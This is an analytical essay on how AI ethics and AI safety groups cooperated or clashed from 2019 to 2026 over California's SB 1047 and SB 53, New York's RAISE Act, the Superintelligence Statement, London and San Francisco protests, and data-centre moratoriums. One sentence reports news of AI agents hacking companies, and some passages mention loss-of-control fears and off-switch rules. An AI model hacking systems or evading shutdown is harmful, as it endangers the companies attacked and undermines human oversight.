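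The clearest example so far of an idea passing from AI ethics to AI safety is the model card. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, later a critic of the pause letter, led a paper proposing these short documents, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Frontier developers now publish much longer versions called system cards. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, lets companies use a model card or system card to make some of the disclosures it requires. The required disclosures include the release date, languages, intended uses and, from the largest developers, assessments of catastrophic risk, but not comparisons of performance between groups.

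The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most deliberate attempt to build a joint organisation for the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite its launch as evidence that work to bridge the fields has already begun. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their paper to its members, also welcome it, but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.

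Another joint effort is the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Deborah Raji, who had audited face software with Joy Buolamwini, co-wrote the January 2025 edition, as did Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report still concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias. The ethics researchers may have influenced the report's text more than its priorities.

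### Insiders and outside testers

People who report problems inside AI companies need much the same legal protection whichever harm they fear. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) traces the demand for such protection from AI ethics to AI safety. Google employees spoke out in 2021 after Timnit Gebru and Mitchell, the co-leads of the company's Ethical AI team, lost their jobs. That year Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Instagram employee, co-sponsored a California measure that lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and thinks advanced AI could contribute to human extinction, called for protection for AI whistleblowers, together with over a dozen people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google.

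SB 53 gave some of them that protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In July 2025 the bill also covered contractors, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed them in September. The law therefore does not protect outside auditors or the red-teamers whom companies hire to attack their own models.

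The cut hurts AI safety more directly, since its evaluators usually work by agreement with the developer. Independent bias auditors work without such agreements, and SB 53 does not address the terms of service that can make their tests risky.

### The coalition behind SB 1047

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The June 2024 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

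The bill had three co-sponsors, and co-sponsoring a bill is a much stronger sign of alliance than signing a joint letter. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth group, wanted safety rules. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted more people to share in the benefits of AI and contributed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who could not afford to rent one. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, says the two sets of demands were combined through "some kind of deal".

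More groups signed up as the bill advanced. The committee's June list already included the service workers' union SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation alongside AI safety laboratories. By September, a press release reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* also listed the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the National Organization for Women, more than 180 artists and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. According to the release, 77% of Californian voters supported the bill, but a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found 62% for and 25% against.

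The actors had their own reasons for supporting California's AI bill. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from copying performers without consent or pay, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the union's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom seemed mainly about stolen voices and lost jobs. A later open letter from people in show business dealt more directly with existential risk. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reported that more than 120 actors and producers signed it.

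Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who considered the AI safety movement a friend of technological progress, told it to keep away from such partners. He wrote that some of them did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI, and he feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause". Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replied that the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had covered the bill more fairly than he expected. Alexander suspected that many on the left had sincerely believed the AI safety movement served the technology companies, and that the fight over the bill had shown them otherwise.

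Some of the usual critics of the AI industry withheld full support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the local group Oakland Privacy would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. Mozilla (2024) welcomed CalCompute in a letter but defended open models, which anyone can download and change. It argued that these models are easier for civil society groups and regulators to test and help to protect civil rights. Many people in AI safety worry that nobody can recall such a model once criminals have it. Among the engaged papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, openness was the only theme that some groups discussed significantly more than others.

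Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for companies to disclose their training data. They liked SB 1047 at first, although it did not address their main concern. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) explain that their support weakened in August, when Wiener dropped the planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. They called the result a "lapdog" and worried that legislators would consider AI dealt with.

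In ABC News' *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, praised the attempt to prevent harm before products reach the market. But she said it left out much that was already happening, such as bias in the algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody actually held this view, but it resembles Myers West's complaint, because an algorithm that sets wages can do harm without being large. The veto left California without the protections that either Myers West or Wiener wanted.

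### SB 53 and the groups that stayed away

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. In effect, it makes responsible scaling policies a legal duty, although each company still writes its own.

The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than fifty supporters. The next table shows how the coalition changed, with examples from each side.

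| Supporters | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research | Secure AI Project, Redwood Research, Future of Life Institute |
| Unions | SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA, California Federation of Labor Unions | SEIU California, California Federation of Labor Unions |
| Parents' and children's groups | Parents Together | Parents Together, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
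| Privacy and digital rights groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, if amended | Oakland Privacy, Center for Digital Democracy, Center for AI and Digital Policy |
| Frontier AI companies | xAI, and Anthropic after changes | Anthropic |

Oakland Privacy moved to full support of SB 53. So did the Transparency Coalition, although the bill was weaker than the one the coalition had called a lapdog. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reports that Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy and other groups asked Newsom to sign because regulators had failed to act when social media appeared. That argument applies equally to concerns about teenagers' mental health and about human extinction.

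SB 53 also provided for a joint body, a fourteen-member consortium that would design CalCompute. Three seats were for unions and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium depended on funding from the legislature.

Lawmakers weakened the bill to widen the coalition behind it. To satisfy business groups, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some of those groups still opposed the bill.

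The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, the ACLU or the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because small organisations ignore many bills, but the law's narrow scope probably gave them little reason to get involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Facial recognition software could cause a wrongful arrest every week for years without meeting that definition.

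AI safety's new partners were mostly unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigners. These groups share AI ethics' concern with harms AI already causes, but hardly any of the researchers who had measured those harms became partners too.

### New York and the fight over federal pre-emption

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to pre-empt state AI regulation for years, meaning that federal law would override state law. State attorneys general from both parties had opposed the provision. Soon afterwards Carnegie Endowment (2025) described frontier AI bills in three states, including one from a Republican in Michigan.

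New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was the toughest. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain severe risks, given companies 72 hours to report an incident, against 15 days in SB 53, and fined them up to $30 million for repeat offences. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, appealed to more than one constituency. Their case, given in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, cites the International AI Safety Report on disruption to jobs as well as on biological attacks and loss of control. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 against AI regulation in the state that year.

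On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, but only after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York enacted the changes in March 2026, keeping the shorter deadline for reporting incidents (IAPP, *The new frontier*).

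Opponents of pre-emption also had to decide whether a national law modelled on California's SB 53 would be acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that it would not, because nobody systematically checks whether companies comply and enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Anthropic preferred national rules to a patchwork of state laws, but backed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for federal action.

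A federal ban on state AI laws would threaten a state's rules on biased hiring software as much as its rules on biological weapons, so both groups of reformers have a reason to resist it. Within California, though, SB 53's supporters accepted a clause that stops cities from passing their own rules on frontier models. Campaigners against facial recognition had won most of their bans in cities. The clause leaves those bans in place, but people who want rules on frontier AI can no longer win them city by city in the same way.

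The partners also opposed each other in elections. In spring 2026 Wiener was running for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* also describes a North Carolina primary in which a campaign fund led by an AI safety advocate backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Senator Sanders.

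### Who benefits from the shared work

Critics of audits say that audits can certify practices auditors ought to question, and SB 53 gives these critics a new example. A company that writes, publishes and follows its own framework can truthfully say it obeys the law. If it weakens the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This improves on the unannounced changes Zhu found in developers' policies, but the law would not stop a company from dropping a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

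Eleveld and Jaisimha's fear that a weak law would block a stronger one partly came true in New York. Hochul used California's SB 53 as the model for cutting back the RAISE Act, a tougher bill awaiting her signature. Supporters of SB 53 can answer that without it she might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

Critics similarly complain that AI safety research helps companies sell their products. Roytburg and Miller mention this charge of "safetywashing" and cite a 2024 paper on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. If more capable models always score better on a safety test, a company can present ordinary product development as safety work. Critics are also suspicious of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which makes a chatbot more pleasant to use as well as less likely to do harm. Over a third of the confrontational papers in Gyevnár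 and Kasirzadeh's study discuss this kind of method, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. The confrontational papers express doubt that people's conflicting values can fit into a single target.

Reformers can reasonably reply that a safeguard is no worse for being profitable, just as seat belts are no worse for helping to sell cars. The better test is whether a company keeps a safeguard that reduces its sales, and there is no way to know that in advance from a voluntary framework.

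Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that cooperation is sometimes a mistake and that open confrontation can expose real disagreements. Their data give this some support. Among papers that bridged the two fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight with the knowledge and legal power to enforce it, compared with 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. Among the confrontational ethics papers, 7 of 26 discussed it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the ethics scholars most interested in enforceable oversight more often attack AI safety than work with it, even though many of the safety researchers who want to cooperate share that interest.

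## October 2025 to March 2026: joint statements and marches to stop AI

While reformers bargained over state laws, people who wanted to stop the most advanced AI turned to petitions and marches. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they published two statements signed by unusually mixed groups, marched through London with campaigners against AI's existing harms, and protested in San Francisco. The London marchers came closest to joining AI ethics and AI safety, but the partners conceded very little to each other, and by December 2026 they were organising separate events.

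### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would have no time limit and would not apply to existing models.

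Some signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it only required adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell's description seems too modest, because the text sets out a moratorium that would work as a ban until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

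Under the condition about public support, superintelligence would stay prohibited until the public wanted it, even if every expert thought it was safe. Abolitionists in AI ethics similarly argue that a face recognition system can work perfectly and still be unwelcome.

The institute published a poll of American adults with the text. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% held the strict view that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The institute combined the two groups to get 64%. Fortune (2025) quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development, which would count everyone who wanted mild regulation,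 or had no opinion, as an opponent of the race.

Dean Ball, who had also opposed California's SB 1047, said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that developers first prove their systems safe, because he could not see how research would continue under it. He also worried about the global authority needed to enforce such a rule. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but legislators writing the law would still have to answer Ball's question.

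Some supporters thought the text's prohibition was too narrow. One wanted it to cover AI that only matched human abilities, because anyone with such a system could make it superhuman by adding hardware. A wider prohibition would have been closer to the positions of the strictest safety campaigners and of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who in 2024 had opposed attempts to build general AI.

By July 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected. The best-known signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Harry and Meghan campaign on online safety, which involves harms that technology already causes. But none of the roughly 25 signatories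 Hardin names in the launch announcement is known for auditing biased algorithms or campaigning against police AI. This is only weak evidence about who else signed, because announcements tend to feature famous people.

This was an alliance of the first grade, a shared signature.

### London, 28 February 2026

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the march in London with Pull the Plug, a group only a few months old. Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film as a story editor, started Pull the Plug with Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Two smaller partners were Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns against corporations that it blames for young people's poor mental health, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

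The marchers went past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Google. Estimates of the turnout differ:

- PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers.
- Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gave an estimate of 300 at the peak.
- Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a meeting after the march.
- A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) mentioned "thousands".

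The first three figures are compatible, because people came and went. The last looks inflated by enthusiasm. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen PauseAI had attracted the previous summer.

PauseAI wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would do in principle. Pull the Plug wanted the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then decide policy, and to carry out their decisions. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarises a joint appeal that contained both demands.

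The two demands could easily conflict. If an assembly voted to let companies keep training larger models under close supervision, Pull the Plug would have got what it asked for, but PauseAI would have lost. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes the group as neither against technology nor "anti-AI". It aims to take control of AI away from a handful of American companies, so people who want AI abolished would find it an uncertain ally. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer also wrote that the placards were not against technology.

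Marchers came for many reasons. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who were angry that AI companies had copied their work, and heard constantly about the water and energy used by data centres. A computing graduate mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Most marchers the reporter asked had not followed that week's big AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the organisers had reached well beyond people who follow AI policy.

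The speakers were just as varied. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. A safety campaigner could reasonably complain that her speech did not explain why training should stop, and Pull the Plug's supporters could have said the same about a speech on extinction. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that the groups disagreed on some things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

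Afterwards the marchers ate together and discussed their fears in small groups, much like the assemblies Pull the Plug wants but on a smaller scale. This was probably the most useful part of the day for building an alliance, because people from both sides had to listen to each other.

PauseAI UK called the march "a great success of coalition building" between the historically opposed interests of AI ethics and AI safety, and said that the two main groups had turned out in equal numbers. A sceptical supporter estimated from this that only about 150 people had come for PauseAI. PauseAI UK replied that many marchers were there for both causes and that 150 was probably a little low. The partnership seems to have made the march considerably larger than PauseAI could have drawn alone that month.

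The label "AI ethics" fits Pull the Plug somewhat loosely. The group campaigns about the harms that AI ethics researchers study, but its founders came from film and climate activism. None of the speakers whom Transformer describes came from the groups that had tested face-analysis software or fought for bans on police AI. Pull the Plug's demand is also closer to reform than to abolition, since the group wants the public to decide how people use AI and doesn't insist on a particular answer.

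The march fits the second grade, a joint event. Pull the Plug also signed a joint appeal that included a call for a global pause, which is a slightly larger step for a group that says it is not against AI.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Four days later the Future of Life Institute and its partners published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles in five groups. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the partners wrote it in several workshops and approved it at a meeting in New Orleans. One principle repeats the Superintelligence Statement almost word for word. Others would require off switches on powerful systems, ban AI that can copy or improve itself, and make company executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm.

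Much of the rest answers complaints that AI ethics researchers had made in 2023 about the pause letter and the industry.

| Complaint in 2023 | What the Declaration asks for |
|---|---|
| A few companies hold too much power | No AI monopolies, and no undue company influence over the rules |
| Talk of "digital minds" lets companies blame the machine | No legal personhood for AI, and legal liability for developers and deployers |
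| Companies exaggerate what models can do | Honest descriptions of abilities and limits |
| Synthetic media is flooding the public | Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work |
| Companies take people's data | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data, including in training sets |
| Companies exploit the workers who label data | No specific protection, only a general call to share prosperity |
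| AI systems discriminate | Nothing |

The preamble also warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres made a similar charge in 2024, when they traced the race for general AI partly to transhumanism. Conservatives in the coalition shared this concern for different reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted by Hardin, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

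Since 2023 the institute had moved a long way towards its critics, or at least had endorsed a much wider set of concerns. But none of the Declaration's 33 principles mentions the police or discrimination, the subject on which AI ethics had done most of its work. The Declaration also doesn't call for an end to face recognition, which an abolitionist might want, although its principles on privacy and liberty point loosely in that direction.

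As of May 2026, the supporters included some people from that side. The most striking is Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and formerly the chief adviser to the AI Now Institute. When technology leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, she mocked them for overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute. Three years later she endorsed a document that includes a ban on superintelligence. Darío Maestro, legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which fights police surveillance in New York, also signed. So did Marc Rotenberg, but he had already signed the pause letter, so his support was not much of a change.

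The list did not include Gebru, Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini or Deborah Raji, or the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Whittaker may have changed her mind about superintelligence, or she may simply have liked a text that gives more space to corporate power and privacy than to extinction.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of support, because anyone could sign on the website, and later signatories include a travel agent and a twelve-year-old boy. The commitment was also loose. In the version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dated to the January meeting, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, a supporting organisation, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

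For most signatories this was another first-grade alliance. Among the people who attended the workshops, the alliance came close to the third grade for a few months, because they had to agree on wording with partners they would normally oppose. But the Future of Life Institute remained the dominant partner. It published the text and launched a separate advertising campaign on the same theme, with a budget of up to $8 million.

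### Stop the AI Race

On 21 March 2026, protesters in San Francisco demonstrated under the name Stop the AI Race. They aimed their demand at the people who work for AI companies and asked for a conditional pause, in which a company stops developing more powerful models if its rivals do the same.

Hunger strikes in September 2025 helped lead to these statements and marches. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about SB 1047, did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office, but asked only that Hassabis say publicly that his company would halt if the other leading developers agreed to halt too.

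The conditional version is meant to remove the companies' usual excuse. Suppose there are four leading developers, and each says that it can't stop alone because the other three would overtake it:

1. The first company promises to stop once the other three have made the same promise. It loses nothing yet, because it can keep training in the meantime.
2. The second and third companies make the same promise, also without giving anything up.
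3. When the fourth company promises, it meets everyone's condition, and all four have to stop together.

Anthropic had removed its own commitment to pause a month earlier, and defended this partly by pointing to competitors who would not stop. A promise to stop if the others did would have met that objection, but it is easy to make insincerely. If one company is certain to refuse, the other three can make the promise and get good publicity without having to stop. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as stopping and let someone check, and Hassabis's support in principle had not committed Google DeepMind to either.

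Company staff are a sensible audience, because developers cannot easily replace them. Google employees used the same power against military AI in 2018, in a campaign that AI ethics scholars admired, and this shared tactic could have been a basis for an alliance. The demand offered AI ethics campaigners much less, because a pause on new frontier models would leave in place every system that police, landlords and employers now use. Of the four events, this was the narrowest alliance between the two fields.

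### Two kinds of breadth

The organisers of the two statements were proudest of drawing support from across party lines. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute asked who would have predicted "Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signing the same open letter". Bannon and Rice both later endorsed the Declaration, along with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, evangelical leaders and the American Federation of Teachers.

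That breadth helps in a legislature, where a bill needs votes from both parties. But it does not show that AI ethics and AI safety have come together, since Bannon and Rice belong to neither field. A coalition that includes both the far right and the labour movement can still leave out nearly everyone who has studied biased software.

Including conservatives may make it harder to include campaigners against police surveillance. Many of these campaigners also oppose the Trump administration's immigration raids and would have good reason to stay off a list with Trump's former strategist on it. Conservative partners might also have objected to principles about racism or policing, which would help explain why the Declaration has none. This is a guess about motives. Whittaker and Maestro signed anyway, so the other signatories did not deter everyone.

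By contrast, the London march brought together people who feared extinction and people who feared for their jobs, their art or the environment, but its partners were mostly on the left or outside party politics. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote that the march's message was close to the climate group's own demands, and that the group would join another march a month later, which she linked to climate, racial and migrant justice. Someone drawn to the Declaration by its defence of the family might have felt out of place in London.

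### What happened to the partnerships

The London partners do not seem to have marched together again. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 5 December 2026. Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had held what it called its largest rally so far, with about 1,000 people, to demand a moratorium on advanced AI.

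The December organisers invited anyone concerned about AI. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation. Its sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The call mentions neither extinction nor the global pause that had been half of the joint appeal in February. Some marchers still expressed safety fears, carrying placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

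The separate marches do not prove that the groups fell out, since PauseAI had less need of a partner by then. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings about extinction. PauseAI UK had said in the spring that focusing on future AI would let it grow faster than groups focused on existing harms. On that reasoning, a joint march helps a small organisation but distracts it as it grows. Pull the Plug also had its own project, and its December march ended with a meeting to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

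In the United States, Stop the AI Race remained small on its own but joined a much wider coalition. About two dozen people came to its rally outside Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October and listed 18 partner organisations. They included Stop the AI Race, Evitable (run by the AI safety researcher David Krueger), the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Schools Drop ICE, a campaign named after the US immigration enforcement agency.

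The walkout's demand was "Freeze AI Now", and its page recruited people by warning that AI could kill all humans. The walkout is the closest American counterpart to the London march, and Schools Drop ICE brought in a cause much closer to the concerns of AI ethics abolitionists than anything in the Declaration. The walkout's partners came almost entirely from the left and from AI safety, and did not include the AI Now Institute, DAIR or the Algorithmic Justice League.

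## December 2025 to August 2026: the campaign to halt data centres

The marchers of early 2026 wanted an end to the training of more capable AI, which no company or government gave them. Opponents of data centres were meanwhile asking for less and often getting it. Companies need ever larger data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run frontier AI. Each new site needs land, electricity and usually a local permit, so a planning board can reject one without taking a position on superintelligence.

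### Why so many people can want the same halt

On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly for Meta. More than 100 of them spoke, according to Understanding AI, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. One organiser described the protesters as ranging from goths to grandmothers with walkers. The township passed a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later gave up the project.

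Heatmap, a news site about climate and energy, counted more than 25 data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Those projects represented over $50 billion of spending by AI companies. Developers cancelled about 40% of the projects that met opposition, a record that no campaign for a pause in training has matched.

A halt to construction can also unite people who disagree about AI itself, because each group gets part of what it wants.

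| Worry | What a halt to construction would do | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Stop new data centres from adding to demand | Demand from existing data centres, electric cars and factories |
| Water and pollution | Spare the places where companies want to build next | Sites that are already running |
| Jobs | Slow the spread of automation | Models already on sale. Building workers would lose work at once |
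| Surveillance | Limit how much more data companies and governments can process | Police software that runs on existing computers |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Slow the growth of computing power for training | Training on computers that companies already have |

Campaigners against police AI would probably gain the least from a halt. A face search needs little computing power, so police could keep running searches on the machines they have now. Constant analysis of video from thousands of cameras needs far more, so a halt might limit that.

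The potential partners also disagree about facts. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and Heatmap found that press reports gave it as the main reason for local opposition. Understanding AI and some people in AI safety argue that campaigners greatly exaggerate the problem, because data centres use little water compared with factories and farms. The complaint about electricity is sounder, because data centres use a lot of it and utilities sometimes charge all their customers for the extra equipment.

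### From 230 groups to 520

On 8 December 2025, more than 230 organisations sent Congress a letter organised by the environmental group Food & Water Watch (*230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). They asked for a national moratorium on approving and building data centres until regulations protected communities and the environment. The letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (Food & Water Watch, 2025), estimates that a tripling of data centres in five years would use as much electricity as about 30 million households. It also repeats an AI executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

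Most of the signatories were environmental groups, some as local as 100 Grannies in Iowa. Opponents of pipelines, fracking and cryptocurrency mining signed too. No AI safety organisation signed, and neither did the AI Now Institute or DAIR. Campaigners outside AI ethics and AI safety started the national demand.

The AI Now Institute then supported the campaign with advice in *Moratoriums*, which recommends that local halts last at least 180 days so that residents have time to find out and take part. One of its examples is Groton, Connecticut, which passed a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later permanently banned only those larger than 12,500.

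The guide also explains why local halts are not enough. After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved a project across the state line, where it would still affect the same residents' air and water. In North Carolina, a developer withdrew from the town of Matthews and proposed a data centre about a hundred miles away. The institute concludes that only the federal government can deal with such moves properly. Reformers in AI safety use a similar argument about countries to oppose a national halt.

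On 11 June 2026, more than 520 organisations sent Congress a second letter. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes its demand as a halt to new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, whereas the December letter had covered all new ones. That day, campaigners also launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share resources and support local fights. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) names eight groups on its coordinating committee. MediaJustice, which campaigns for racial justice in media and technology, is the closest of these to AI ethics. Its organiser Myaisha Hayes argued that developers disproportionately target low-income, rural and non-white communities.

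The coalition is a lasting joint organisation, which is the third grade of alliance. However, no AI safety organisation sits on the committee, so the coalition connects AI ethics with environmentalists but not with AI safety.

The campaign had mixed results in the states. Maine's legislature voted to stop issuing permits until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project with strong local support. New York's legislators passed a one-year moratorium in June, and the state then issued an executive order pausing environmental permits for data centres of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), published in late July, called the order the first statewide moratorium and counted at least 100 local ones.

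Brookings, a research institute in Washington, took a reformer's view of these halts. It argued that slowing construction would not reduce demand for computing power. It said towns need facts about water and electricity use, enforceable protection for people who pay electricity bills, and agreements that give communities some of the benefits. A halt could give towns time to secure these, but only if officials used it well.

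### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national bill on 25 March 2026, four days after the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of computers. Companies could keep running existing data centres.

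The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

1. The federal government approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share the economic gains, partly through policies that prevent job losses.
3. New data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected communities can approve or reject them.

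One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

The first condition resembles the demand with the widest appeal across the two fields, that companies prove a system is safe before selling it. It would apply to face recognition software if Congress counted that as an AI product. The other conditions are harder to satisfy, since it is unclear how any law could guarantee that no one loses a job to AI. In practice, Congress would decide when it had done enough to meet the conditions.

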